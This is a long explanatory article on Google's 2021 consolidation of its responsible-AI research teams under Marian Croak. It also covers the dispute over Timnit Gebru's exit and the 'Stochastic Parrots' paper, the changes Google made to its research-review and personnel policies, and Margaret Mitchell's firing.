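# Google's February 2021 responsible-AI reorganisation under Marian Croak and its investigation of Timnit Gebru's exit

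## Gebru's exit and what her team asked Google to change

On 18 and 19 February 2021, Google put its research teams for responsible AI, its term for work on the ethics, fairness and accessibility of AI systems, under one vice president, Marian Croak. Over the same two days it closed an internal investigation, announced new personnel and research policies, and fired Margaret Mitchell, the founder of its Ethical AI team. Eleven weeks earlier, Google had parted with Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who co-led that team with Mitchell, after a clash over a research paper that managers wanted withdrawn. Google says it accepted Gebru's resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her.

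### The Ethical AI team and its managers

Mitchell came to Google from Microsoft in 2016. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) recounts that at Microsoft she had worked on software that describes images in words, and had noticed that it called a pale-skinned figure a "person" and a dark-skinned one a "Black person". At Google she tried to change how the company developed products so that they would not disproportionately harm particular groups. In 2017 two colleagues asked her to become their manager, which was the start of the Ethical AI team, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, credited its existence to Mitchell's pushing rather than Google's generosity.

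Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. She had co-founded Black in AI, a group for Black researchers in the field, and had become known earlier that year for a study of commercial software that guesses people's gender from photographs. The software was nearly perfect on white men but often wrong on Black women.

By 2020 the team had about a dozen members, including sociologists and anthropologists. It mainly did research but also advised product groups. For example, after a team member spoke to a Gmail engineer, the service stopped suggesting replies with gendered pronouns. Google had a handful of other teams working on responsible AI. Simonite describes them as more closely tied to the company's business priorities, and the Ethical AI team as freer to choose its questions.

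Gebru and Mitchell reported to Samy Bengio, a research director whom they came to regard as an ally. Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, ranked above Bengio, and Jeff Dean led the division. Sundar Pichai was chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

The team's relations with its managers were already poor. In late 2018 Gebru and Mitchell told Dean that women in the division were getting lower titles than less-qualified men, and that managers were excluding and undermining them. Dean disputed that women were systematically in lower positions than they deserved, people familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg. In 2020 the team spent months answering questions from lawyers and Waymo staff before it could test whether pedestrian-detection data from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, worked equally well for all skin tones. But Dean helped Gebru get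 promoted that spring, and had approved extra posts for the team.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The paper at the centre of the dispute was about large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing, mostly from the web. Google was by then using its model, BERT, in its search engine. In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of the technology. Two other responsible-AI teams had attended, but nobody had invited theirs.

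That month Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of such models. Bender had not, and suggested they write a paper together. Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and one of Bender's graduate students joined them. Within about a month they submitted "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" to a leading conference on fairness in computing. The title likens the software to a parrot that repeats words without understanding them.

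The paper contained no new experiments. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) gives its argument from a draft, which named four risks:

- Training the models uses a great deal of energy and money. The benefits go mostly to wealthy organisations, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest.
- The training texts are too numerous for anyone to audit, so abusive language gets in, and people with little access to the internet are barely represented.
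- Money and effort go into models that manipulate language well, at the expense of work on systems that might understand it or that could learn from smaller, carefully chosen data.
- Fluent text fools people, which makes the models useful for misinformation and their mistakes hard to spot.

Gebru had told Google's communications staff about the paper, and when she mentioned it to Dean in October, he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". The paper also passed an internal review before it went to the conference.

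On Thursday 19 November, with about two and a half hours' notice, Kacholia called a video meeting and told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names from it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing criticisms of the paper, with instructions to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. By Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the document contained no specific edits. It described the paper as too bleak and stated that Google had "engineered" its uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Google later told Simonite that managers limited how they shared the feedback because they feared Gebru would spread it around the company.

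Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she spent the holiday writing a six-page reply and asked for conversation "rather than just further orders". On Monday 30 November, Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that the paper had been withdrawn or the names removed from it.

### Resignation or firing

On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team was stable. According to CNN's *How one employee's exit shook Google and the AI industry*, she also required meetings with Dean and a second executive about the treatment of researchers.

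Gebru sent the other email to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full. She described the order to retract and the confidential feedback, accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices", and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because leaders faced no consequences for ignoring them. She recommended seeking outside pressure, such as from Congress.

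Gebru was on holiday the next evening when one of her staff messaged to ask whether she had resigned. She found a note in her personal inbox from Kacholia, who wrote that Google could not meet the conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". Kacholia cited parts of the message to the mailing list as a reason, calling them inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Google had already cut off Gebru's corporate account. According to the team, nobody had consulted Bengio.

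Gebru tweeted that Google had "immediately fired" her. She later clarified that nobody had used that word, according to CNN's *Tensions in Google's ethical AI group increase as it sends demands*. Her team said Google had "resignated" her, and she told VentureBeat that she had asked to discuss the matter after her holiday. Dean gave staff Google's account on 3 December. He said Gebru had written that she would leave and "work on an end date" unless Google met her demands, and that the company accepted "her decision to resign".

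Both sides agree that Gebru set conditions and wrote that she would leave if Google refused them. Even in Dean's account, though, she had left the date open, and Kacholia made the departure immediate, giving Gebru's conduct as the reason. The two sides still disagree about whether a conditional offer to leave later counts as a resignation that an employer can accept immediately.

Dean wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper and had received this draft a day before its deadline. Gebru denied that two weeks was a requirement, and said her team had looked at 140 recent Google papers and found that most were approved within a day of submission. Several researchers told Bloomberg that the company had enforced the rule unevenly. Dean also wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", above all newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. The draft had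 128 references. MIT Technology Review found that the draft cited several efforts to cut the cost of models and to measure their bias, and that it argued these efforts fell short. Some of the newer work Dean had in mind may still have been missing, but authors normally deal with a missing citation by revising, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

It is still unclear who decided to stop the paper, and why. One employee with experience of Google's review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". Others suspected a turf battle with responsible-AI teams that had closer links to products.

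### The sensitive-topics review

The dispute drew attention to a change in how Google vetted research. The standard review covered problems such as leaked trade secrets. In 2020 the company added a check for "sensitive topics", which began in June according to three employees cited in Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up certain subjects. According to an internal page, "seemingly inoffensive projects" were increasingly raising ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

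The list covered the analysis of faces and sentiment, and any sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. It also covered studies of bias in Google's own services, which make up much of what an ethics team at Google would want to study. The dozens of other entries included China, Iran, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, religion, insurance, home security, location data, telecoms, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content.

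Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to show its technology in a negative light. The best documented case involved a paper on recommendation systems such as YouTube's. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from real challenges. The authors had raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation in their draft. In the published version, they wrote instead that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and they removed every reference to Google products.

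The evidence on the other papers is thinner. One source said reviewers had asked for a softer description of errors by Google Translate. A paper on language models showed that they can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Its authors removed a discussion of legal risks after more than 100 emails with reviewers. Mitchell told Reuters that blocking papers on grounds unrelated to peer review would be "a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment, though Dean had said that month that the company was working to improve its review of papers.

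Reuters could not establish whether "Stochastic Parrots" had gone through the sensitive-topics check. Dean described the paper's review as part of the "regular process". That puzzled Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, who said reviewers had only checked his papers for sensitive disclosures, never for the quality of the literature review.

### The open letter and the December letter

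Within days of Gebru's exit, her supporters published an open letter on Medium. They called her exit "unprecedented research censorship" and asked Google to explain its decision on the paper. By 4 December more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed. The totals rose to over 2,600 and 4,300 by 15 December and had barely changed by the second week of March 2021, when CNN counted nearly 2,700 employees and over 4,300 others.

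The Ethical AI team wrote separately, and with more specific requests. On 16 December, a week after Pichai had promised staff a review of the episode, Hanna sent him and other executives a six-page letter on the team's behalf, entitled "The Future of Ethical AI at Google Research". The researchers asked for the following:

- Google should take Kacholia out of the team's reporting chain. "We have lost trust in her as a leader," they wrote, in a passage that Eidelson and Bergen (2020), in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*, quote. Their grievance was that she had gone around Bengio to remove Gebru without warning.
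- Google should explain how the exit came about. Managers should also stop calling it a resignation, which the team described as "gaslighting" in a passage quoted in NPR's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted*.
- Dean and Kacholia should apologise to Gebru for how they had treated her.
- Google should offer Gebru her job back "at a higher level".
- The company should commit itself publicly to academic integrity. The team wanted freedom to contest Google's "short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas", and openness about how the company reviewed papers.
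- Google's leaders should take training in racial literacy, meaning how to recognise and talk about racism.
- Nobody who had supported Gebru should suffer for it. The researchers had more than firings in mind, and wrote that Google often harmed workers "without outright firing them".

Dastin and Dave (2020), in *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing*, report that the team also asked for an investigation into how Google handled employees' complaints about working conditions. Gebru had made several such complaints.

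Some of the team's requests were easier to verify than others. It would be clear whether Google had removed Kacholia from the reporting chain or made Gebru an offer. A commitment to academic integrity would be much easier to announce, but its value would depend on how reviewers handled the next paper that was awkward for Google. On the day the team sent its letter, nine members of Congress, including Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Yvette Clarke, wrote to Pichai with questions about the review of Gebru's exit and Google's publication policies.

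### Mitchell loses access

Mitchell went on leading the team and openly criticised Google over Gebru. In January she wrote a script to search her corporate Gmail for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory, according to Simonite's sources inside the company. By 20 January Google had locked her out of its systems. Google said it had detected an account copying thousands of files out of the company and passing them to several outside accounts, according to *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (Kahn, 2021). The company placed her on leave while it investigated, which left the team with neither of its leads at work, and fired her on 19 February.

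## How the new organisation under Marian Croak was built

Google announced Croak's appointment on Thursday 18 February 2021, in a blog post and a six-minute video interview. The new unit was called the Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise, and Google later renamed it Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. It belonged to Google Research, as the Ethical AI team already did, so Jeff Dean stayed at the top of the reporting line.

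### The reporting line

| Position | Before 18 February 2021 | After 18 February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the division | Jeff Dean | Jeff Dean |
| Vice president | Megan Kacholia | Marian Croak |
| Research director | Samy Bengio | Bengio no longer in the line |
| Leads of the Ethical AI team | Margaret Mitchell and, until December, Timnit Gebru | Mitchell, on leave until Google fired her on 19 February; both posts still empty in April |

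Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, citing a person familiar with the changes, that Kacholia would no longer oversee these researchers. This met the demand in the December letter that she leave the team's reporting chain.

The letter had not asked Google to move Bengio, but he lost the team as well. According to Bloomberg, he had managed hundreds of people across the Ethical AI team and other research groups. Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021) wrote in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* that the reorganisation cut his responsibilities. He was left with some researchers in Google Brain, an AI group within the division, and resigned in April.

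The reorganisation therefore separated the team from both the manager it distrusted and the one it regarded as an ally. On paper, it also put the team one reporting level closer to Dean, who had publicly defended Google's handling of Gebru's exit.

### Ten teams, five or six, or dozens

The Ethical AI team was a small part of what Croak took over. Google confirmed that she would manage ten teams, including a dozen scientists who studied the ethics of AI, according to Reuters' *Google names exec to oversee responsible AI research after staff unrest* (2021). Between them, Reuters and Grant and Bass identified these kinds of work:

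- ethics, which was the Ethical AI team's field;
- fairness in machine learning, in computer vision (software that interprets images) and in natural language processing (software that handles text);
- engineering, by people who built fairness products;
- accessibility;
- "social good", which Croak later described as covering areas such as health and disaster preparedness;
- fairness in health algorithms.

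In May 2021 Croak said Google would double her unit to 200 researchers, which implies it had about 100 at the time. The Ethical AI team would have made up roughly an eighth of it.

Google staff and documents have given three different figures for the number of teams:

- **Ten.** Google gave Reuters this figure in February 2021. A company representative repeated it in May, in a statement quoted in Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021).
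- **Five or six.** Tulsee Doshi, the new organisation's head of product, gave this as the original number in a 2022 interview for Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team*.
- **Dozens.** Google wrote in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that it had consolidated "dozens of research and technical teams".

None of these accounts lists all the teams or explains why the figures differ. "Dozens" is the hardest to reconcile with the unit's size, because even two dozen teams would have averaged about four people each.

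Bloomberg wrote that Croak received "most" of the teams and individuals working on responsible AI. Doshi said that product, legal and policy teams with related duties remained separate, as did researchers who studied fairness in specialised areas such as visual perception. Google later moved the accessibility team out of Croak's unit and into what Doshi called the company's "core" business.

### Croak's background

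Croak came to Google in 2014 from the telecommunications company AT&T, where she had been a senior vice president responsible for advanced research, according to Google's *Marian Croak, VP, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology*. She holds more than 200 patents, many of them on voice over IP, the technology that carries phone calls over the internet. Tech Brew reported in 2021 that her patents on surveillance technology had drawn criticism after her appointment.

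At Google, Croak had run site reliability engineering, which keeps large online services running, for the advertising business, YouTube and its internal systems. She had also worked on bringing public Wi-Fi to India's railways.

Croak's link to the ethics of technology was mostly academic. She had a doctorate in social psychology and quantitative analysis, and her dissertation examined the social factors that influence intergroup bias and altruistic behaviour. She told Hejazi Moghadam (2021), in *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google*, that she had "always approached engineering with that kind of mindset". Hejazi Moghadam, a programme manager at Google Research, called responsible AI "a new project" for her, and Google's account of her career in the announcement included no earlier research on AI ethics.

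Croak knew the dispute firsthand. In 2020 she sat on the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives that rules on Google's most difficult AI cases. Gebru had told her about "Stochastic Parrots" before managers objected to it, and Croak had asked for a copy. Grant and Bass reported that a few days after Gebru's exit, Croak moderated a meeting between Dean and Kacholia on one side and researchers and the Black Googlers Network, an employee group, on the other.

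Reuters said Croak, one of Google's few Black executives, had been among those trying to broker a way forward between staff and management. On the day of the announcement, she told employees that she respected Gebru and that what had happened to her was unfortunate. That May, she called the departures a tragedy and said she had taken the post because she thought she could provide some stability, according to Kanebridge News' *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*.

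### Her programme

In the blog post, Croak said that researchers and applied engineers should design frameworks, software and best practices together. She said that research should inform the engineering and that Google should share the research publicly. She was "thrilled to support teams doing both pure research as well as applied research". Her support mattered to the Ethical AI team, which mainly did research, but it was only a statement of intent because her remarks in the post did not cover how Google would review papers before publication.

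She also planned a "critical assessment of all the AI systems" that Google had deployed or was designing, to find "where the gaps are", as quoted in KTVZ's *Google reshuffles AI team leadership after researcher’s controversial departure*. Her staff would then work with the product areas to reduce potential harms. VentureBeat noted that in the video she mentioned self-driving cars and disease diagnosis as possible subjects, but not large language models, the subject of Gebru's paper.

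Croak's third theme was the tone of debate in the field. She said most institutions had written AI principles only in the previous five years, and that those principles were abstract. People who agreed that AI should be fair or safe could still disagree about what that required. "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" she asked. She called the conflict polarising and wanted people to discuss it "in a more diplomatic way".

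Croak took her earlier work on internet telephony as her model. That project had brought together internet specialists who liked to move fast and colleagues who were "very methodical and disciplined". She said there were "huge conflicts", but they settled over time, and the system went on to handle billions of calls.

The comparison fits some of what Croak faced, such as getting researchers and engineers with different habits to work together, but it fits the dispute over Gebru less well. The telephone engineers disagreed about how to build something their company wanted. Gebru and her managers had clashed over how Google vetted papers, and a shared definition of fairness would not have settled that.

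By May, Croak was describing the work as two streams, according to an attendee's account in Shared Assessments' *The Future of Everything*. "AI for Social Good" built services in areas such as healthcare and accessibility, and "Responsible AI" developed ways to check that systems were fair, transparent, private and safe.

### The case for a single organisation

Google's main argument for merging the teams was that they would coordinate better, a reason it gave in its 2021 update. According to the Shared Assessments account, Croak described the company's earlier research on responsible AI as "diffused".

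Doshi made the fullest case for the reorganisation, more than a year after it happened. She told Tech Brew that having one set of leaders had allowed the teams to set "a much more conscious mission" for the whole company. She said they also had more lines of communication and had aligned their goals, and that the reorganisation had given responsible AI more structure and more visibility from the top of Google.

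Her most concrete example was model cards and data cards. A model card is a short standard document that explains what an AI model is for, how well it works for different groups of people and where it is likely to fail. A data card does a similar job for a dataset. Doshi said the merged organisation was turning this work into shared infrastructure so teams across Google could produce the cards more automatically.

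This is a plausible benefit of centralising. A small research group can invent a format, but building and maintaining tools for a whole company takes engineers, and Croak's unit had both researchers and engineers. Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators had introduced model cards, Doshi's best example, in 2019, so the older arrangement could also produce useful ideas. Alex Hanna, who had left the Ethical AI team by the time of Doshi's interview, told Tech Brew that the merger had not widened the remit of responsible AI at Google.

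### Authority over products

Croak's unit could advise Google's product teams, but it had no general power to stop them. Blake Lemoine, a senior engineer in the unit, told Tech Brew in 2022 that organisations such as Search, Ads and YouTube were "in no way, shape, or form" required to get ethics reviews from it. His colleagues instead had to convince product teams that ethics work would make a product better.

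Lemoine named YouTube and Safe Search as exceptions. Both hear from customers when something goes wrong, and both asked for reviews. He also thought Google was "heading in the right direction" overall. Dylan Baker, a software engineer who had left the Ethical AI team, was more pessimistic, and told Tech Brew that product teams had little incentive to change anything for ethical reasons.

Lemoine was one employee, and Google had just placed him on leave when Tech Brew published his remarks. But Google's own description of its review system supports him on the unit's formal powers. In the 2021 update, Google set out three levels of review under its AI Principles, the ethical charter it adopted in 2018:

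1. Product teams had their own specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety.
2. A central team called Responsible Innovation, along with committees for particular areas such as health and cloud computing, reviewed projects.
3. The Advanced Technology Review Council took the hardest cases and those likely to set a precedent.

Google described Croak's organisation in a different part of the document, on research and tools. Even the central review relied partly on persuasion. Google wrote that it "encouraged" employees to take part in the AI Principles process, whereas its Privacy Advisory Council reviewed all projects for privacy concerns.

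Some of the other bodies could turn work down. In 2019 a committee in Google's cloud business rejected a product that assessed creditworthiness, because it could have treated people differently by race or gender. A second cloud committee reviewed custom projects for customers, and its four senior executives had to agree on every decision.

Jana (2022), in *Lift as you lead*, interviewed Croak and Jen Gennai, who led Responsible Innovation. Gennai said her team defined policies and did ethical assessments. Croak's team did scientific research, built tools to detect bias, and measured how far product teams had adopted recommended practices. They cited a new dataset that Google Translate researchers had made to study gender bias. Gennai's staff reviewed it against the AI Principles and recommended publishing a data card, which a designer on Croak's team helped make.

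The Ethical AI team had also lacked formal power before the merger and had relied on persuasion. Mitchell told Bloomberg that when she wanted colleagues to say "facial analysis" instead of "facial recognition", her team had to bring in people two levels higher to be taken seriously. As a vice president, Croak could in principle do more. She had also worked with the advertising business and YouTube, two of the organisations that her staff now had to win over.

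The unit's advice appears to have changed at least one product. Google was developing software that detected abnormal heart rhythms by scanning a fingertip with a phone's camera. According to Kanebridge News, Croak said in May 2021 that her team had helped find that the results were more variable and less accurate for people with darker skin. Google had to deal with the problem before release. Croak gave this account while promoting the unit's work.

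Executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council made the decisions about large language models. In 2021 they ruled that research on the models could continue "cautiously", but that Google should not launch one without a full AI Principles review.

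## The investigation of Gebru's exit and the new policies

### The exit investigation

Sundar Pichai promised an investigation on 9 December 2020, a week after Gebru's exit. In a memo to staff he apologised that the episode had "led some in our community to question their place at Google". He said the company would look at "everything from de-escalation strategies to new processes", according to The Hill's *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher* (2020). He also wanted to know whether there could have been a "more respectful process", as KVNF's *Google CEO Apologizes, Vows To Restore Trust After Black Scientist's Ouster* (2020) reports.

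Those phrases concern how Google parted with Gebru, not whether it should have done so or whether managers were right to stop her paper. Gebru made the same point on Twitter that day. She saw "no plans for accountability" and read the memo as an apology for how things had played out, but not for what Google had done to her. She also thought the talk of de-escalation portrayed her as an "angry Black woman".

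Google's legal team worked with outside counsel on the investigation, a spokesperson told VentureBeat. The employees' open letter had asked for a transparent, public inquiry. Company lawyers can question staff and read records closed to outsiders, but their client was Google, which Gebru might have sued. Staff who already distrusted their managers had little reason to accept the result unless they could read it.

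Google told employees on Friday 19 February 2021, ten weeks after Pichai's promise, that its investigation of Timnit Gebru's exit was over. It declined to say what the investigators had found, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry*. The only public clues to the findings are the policy changes Google announced at the same time, which covered employee departures, retention, diversity and the review of research papers. The investigators may have found problems in all four areas, but Google did not confirm that.

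Some shareholders then proposed that Alphabet's board oversee a third-party study of how well the company protected whistleblowers and publish a report on it. The proposal, printed in Alphabet's *2021 Proxy Statement* (2021), cited Gebru's exit as one of several cases. The board recommended a vote against it, saying that its existing policies were adequate and that it already investigated complaints of retaliation thoroughly.

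### Dean's apology

Staff learned the news of 19 February from an email by Pichai that included comments by Jeff Dean, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. "I understand we could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity," Dean wrote. "And for that, I am sorry." He acknowledged what Gebru's exit had "signified to female technologists", to Black people and other underrepresented groups in the field, and to those who cared about Google's responsible use of AI. He regretted that it had led some of them to question their place at the company.

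Dean admitted fault only in the handling of Gebru's departure, which he still called an "exit". The December letter had asked him and Megan Kacholia to apologise to Gebru, but he apologised to staff and not to her directly. He also did not address the question her case had raised, which NDTV described as whether the AI ethics team could critically examine the technologies Google used in its commercial products.

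Gebru answered on Twitter that afternoon. The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021) quotes her reply in full. She said that she had written an email asking for things and been fired, and that after a three-month investigation Google was promising some of those things "without holding anyone accountable for their actions". Kacholia had lost oversight of the Ethical AI team the day before, but Google did not present that as a result of the investigation and announced no disciplinary action against any manager.

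An anonymous employee told CNN that the memo was "a non-apology" and "vague and hand-wavey", according to KTVZ's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*. In staff poll data that Bloomberg saw that spring, 62% of people reporting to Dean approved of his performance on diversity and inclusion, down 27 percentage points from a year earlier.

Google's position had changed little by September 2022. Kahn (2022), in *Google launches $25 million A.I. sustainability effort with UN*, reported that James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, said that month that the company could have handled Gebru's case differently and called it "unfortunate".

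### Sensitive exits and retention staff

The first new policy, under which human resources specialists would review "sensitive" departures, responded most directly to what had happened to Gebru. The spokesperson told VentureBeat that the term meant "certain employee exits that are sensitive in nature", which does not explain what makes an exit sensitive or who decides. Google also left unclear whether the specialists could delay a departure or only advise on the wording of the letter. Kacholia had needed only about a day to end Gebru's employment, and a reviewer might have changed that outcome only with the power to delay the decision.

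Google confirmed in its 2021 progress update that it had appointed the specialists. It did not say how many cases they had handled or whether they had ever stopped or delayed a departure.

The second policy was to more than double the staff who worked on retaining employees. Fox Business' *Google to evaluate executives on diversity and inclusion*, a Reuters story, describes this as expanding a commitment from June 2020, when Google made a set of promises on racial equity in response to the murder of George Floyd. Part of the increase went to a team that dealt with disputes between workers and their managers.

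This promise has the best record of the four. According to Google's *Our commitments to racial equity*, the company had doubled its "Retention & Progression" team by mid-2021, so that each part of Google had a consultant for underrepresented employees. It planned to triple its investment in the programme by 2022. In the progress update for 2021, Google said the team had "more than doubled". But Google never gave the team's size, and doubling a small team would not have done much for a company with well over a hundred thousand employees.

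The law firm WilmerHale examined retention in a company-wide audit that Alphabet commissioned in September 2021. Its *Report On Google Civil Rights Audit* (2023) describes a team called Stay and Thrive, founded in 2018, that counselled underrepresented employees who were thinking of leaving. Citing Google's 2022 diversity report, the auditors wrote that retention had improved over the previous year for women worldwide and for Black and Latino employees in the United States. Native American employees left at a higher rate in 2021 than before. The figures cover the whole company in a turbulent job market, so they cannot show how much the extra retention staff contributed.

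### Diversity and executives' pay

The most widely reported change was that Google would judge executives at vice president level and above partly on diversity. Axios wrote that Google would tie executives' pay to diversity and inclusion goals, while CNN and Bloomberg wrote that the goals would form part of performance evaluations. Reuters could not get details of what Google would measure or how the results would affect pay.

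By November 2021, Google was evaluating all vice presidents on their "leadership in support of diversity, equity and inclusion", and the result counted towards their ratings and pay, according to the company's *Building a more equitable workplace*. A company can judge such leadership without setting executives a numerical target. Google did not publish the criteria or say how much pay depended on them.

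For years Alphabet had rejected proposals from shareholders and employees to set diversity goals and link executive pay to them. Irene Knapp, a former Google employee who had argued for such a proposal at the 2018 shareholder meeting, was pleased with the change but called it "a bare minimum". In spring 2021 the board opposed another proposal, which cited Gebru's case and asked for a report on whether Alphabet could build sustainability and diversity measures into senior executives' pay plans. The board replied that its compensation committee already considered such goals when it assessed top executives individually.

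Google later built on the policy. WilmerHale reported in 2023 that Google was also using a new performance review system to hold managers accountable for how inclusive their teams were.

In February 2025 Fiona Cicconi, Google's head of human resources, told staff that the company would no longer set "aspirational" diversity hiring goals. She cited court decisions and President Trump's executive orders, which affected Google as a federal contractor. Google also removed a sentence about making diversity, equity and inclusion "part of everything we do" from its annual report to regulators.

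The goals that Cicconi ended dated from 2020, before Gebru's exit. They included a 30% increase in leaders from underrepresented groups by 2025, which Google announced in November 2021 it had already met for Black, Latino and Native American leaders in the United States. A Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2025) mentions the 2021 executive evaluations as background to the retreat but does not report that Google had ended them. Cicconi's memo, printed in The Verge's *Google tells employees why it’s ending DEI hiring goals*, does not mention them. She wrote that Melonie Parker, the chief diversity officer, would review other programmes, including any that "raise risk" or had achieved less than Google hoped. A Google spokesperson confirmed this review in the Los Angeles Times' *Google ends hiring targets tied to diversity* (2025). Pay tied to diversity is an obvious candidate for review, but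 it is unclear whether Google still applies that measure.

### New rules for publishing research

Dean's fourth promise was about how Google approved papers for publication. He wrote in the memo that the process had too many intersecting parts, especially for "sensitive" research, and that it was not always clear what counted as sensitive. Google was building "a more unified, start-to-finish process" so that researchers would know which steps they had to take and who was accountable for each.

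He and other executives gave more detail at a Google Research staff meeting the same day. Reuters heard an hour-long recording of the meeting, and BusinessLIVE published the Reuters account as *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*. Maggie Johnson, the division's chief operating officer, said some teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess a project's risk and help its authors through the reviews. All teams would have it by the end of June, and most papers would need no extra vetting.

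Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who had joined Google from Uber the previous September, told the meeting that Google had to get comfortable with the discomfort of research that criticised the company.

Dean's example suggested where he thought the limits lay. He said Google wanted "responsible AI and ethical AI investigations", including studies of technology's environmental impact. But he objected to researchers citing data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures and Google's efforts to cut emissions. He had made a similar complaint about "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru defended the citation and told Reuters it was "a really bad look" for Google to be so defensive about a paper its peers had cited so often.

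### Carlini's complaint and the lawyers' role

Eleven days before the meeting, Nicholas Carlini had sent hundreds of colleagues an email of about 1,200 words on what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. Carlini was a co-author of "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models", one of the three papers in Reuters' December report. His email listed some of the changes:

- "Concerns" became "considerations", and "dangers" became "risks".
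- The authors had to delete the words "breach" and "sensitive".
- They had to remove references to Google's technology.
- They had to remove their finding that the AI had leaked copyrighted content.

Carlini wrote that it was "very much Big Brother stepping in" when a lawyer made academics replace a word like "worrying" with something that sounded nicer. Google denied that its lawyers had tried to control the tone. It said it had no problem with the topics, but had edited the paper thoroughly because it found legal terms used inaccurately.

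Google's explanation fits some of these edits. "Breach" has a legal meaning, and a lawyer could reasonably want a statement about copyright to be worded carefully. But "concerns" and "dangers" are ordinary words, and replacing them made the sentences milder without making them more accurate. References to Google's own technology are not legal terms either.

Dean's reforms kept lawyers in the review process. According to Bloomberg, one of his February memos gave the legal department a permanent, specific role in reviewing sensitive research and a prominent part in informing research leaders' decisions. Some researchers told Bloomberg that lawyers had become a big part of their work in an unhealthy way. A written role might at least have shown authors whom they were dealing with and at what stage, which was part of what Dean had promised. It also meant that the department behind the edits Carlini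 described would keep advising on the papers most likely to embarrass the company.

Several people told Bloomberg that Dean had also told the ethics researchers they should offer solutions when they raised a problem. Google said he expected them to discuss existing ways of reducing a harm, but did not expect them to invent new ones. That is a normal standard for a scientific paper, though it resembles his main complaint about "Stochastic Parrots".

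Google and its former staff disagree about whether the review improved. In its 2021 progress update, Google said it had revised the process "to increase consistency and transparency". Alex Hanna, who worked on the Ethical AI team until February 2022, told Tech Brew that approval was still "really arduous" and "arbitrary". She said the outcome for a paper depended heavily on who reviewed it. Marian Croak had encouraged the team to continue its research, but the approval process discouraged it, and in Hanna's view the problem "never really got resolved".

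When Tech Brew asked Google in June 2022 whether it had changed the review, the company declined to say, although its own update had reported some changes. The update also listed research on the environmental impact of large models among the year's publications, so Google did allow some research on that subject. But a list of published papers doesn't show what reviewers cut from them or which papers they blocked. Hanna was a critic who had left to work for Gebru's new institute, but gave a more specific account than Google, which did not describe the new rules or publish how many papers its reviewers changed or blocked.

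### The racial-equity assessment

Johnson also announced at the staff meeting that the AI organisation would hire a consulting firm for a wide-ranging assessment of racial equity, the first of its kind in the division. She warned that the recommendations were "going to be pretty hard".

Google does not appear to have published any result of the investigation. A separate audit by the law firm WilmerHale covered the whole company, its products and its effect on society. The auditors held more than 200 interviews and recommended, among other things, that Google better train managers to lead diverse teams and study the make-up of teams that play a key role in civil rights.

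WilmerHale's report is relevant to the secrecy around the exit investigation because the firm left out confidential and legally privileged material but still published its main observations and recommendations. Google could have released a similar summary of what its lawyers found about Gebru's exit, even if it had good reason to protect witnesses' names.

### The firing of Margaret Mitchell

Google fired Margaret Mitchell hours after the memo went out, and she announced it on Twitter, writing, "I'm fired." Earlier that day, the company had declined to tell Axios anything new about her status.

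Google said its investigation had confirmed "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Exfiltration means copying data out of a protected system. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* quotes the statement.

Mitchell, however, said she had acted "to raise concerns about race and gender inequity". A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Mitchell had been sending her emails with Gebru about discrimination to a personal Google Drive account and other addresses.

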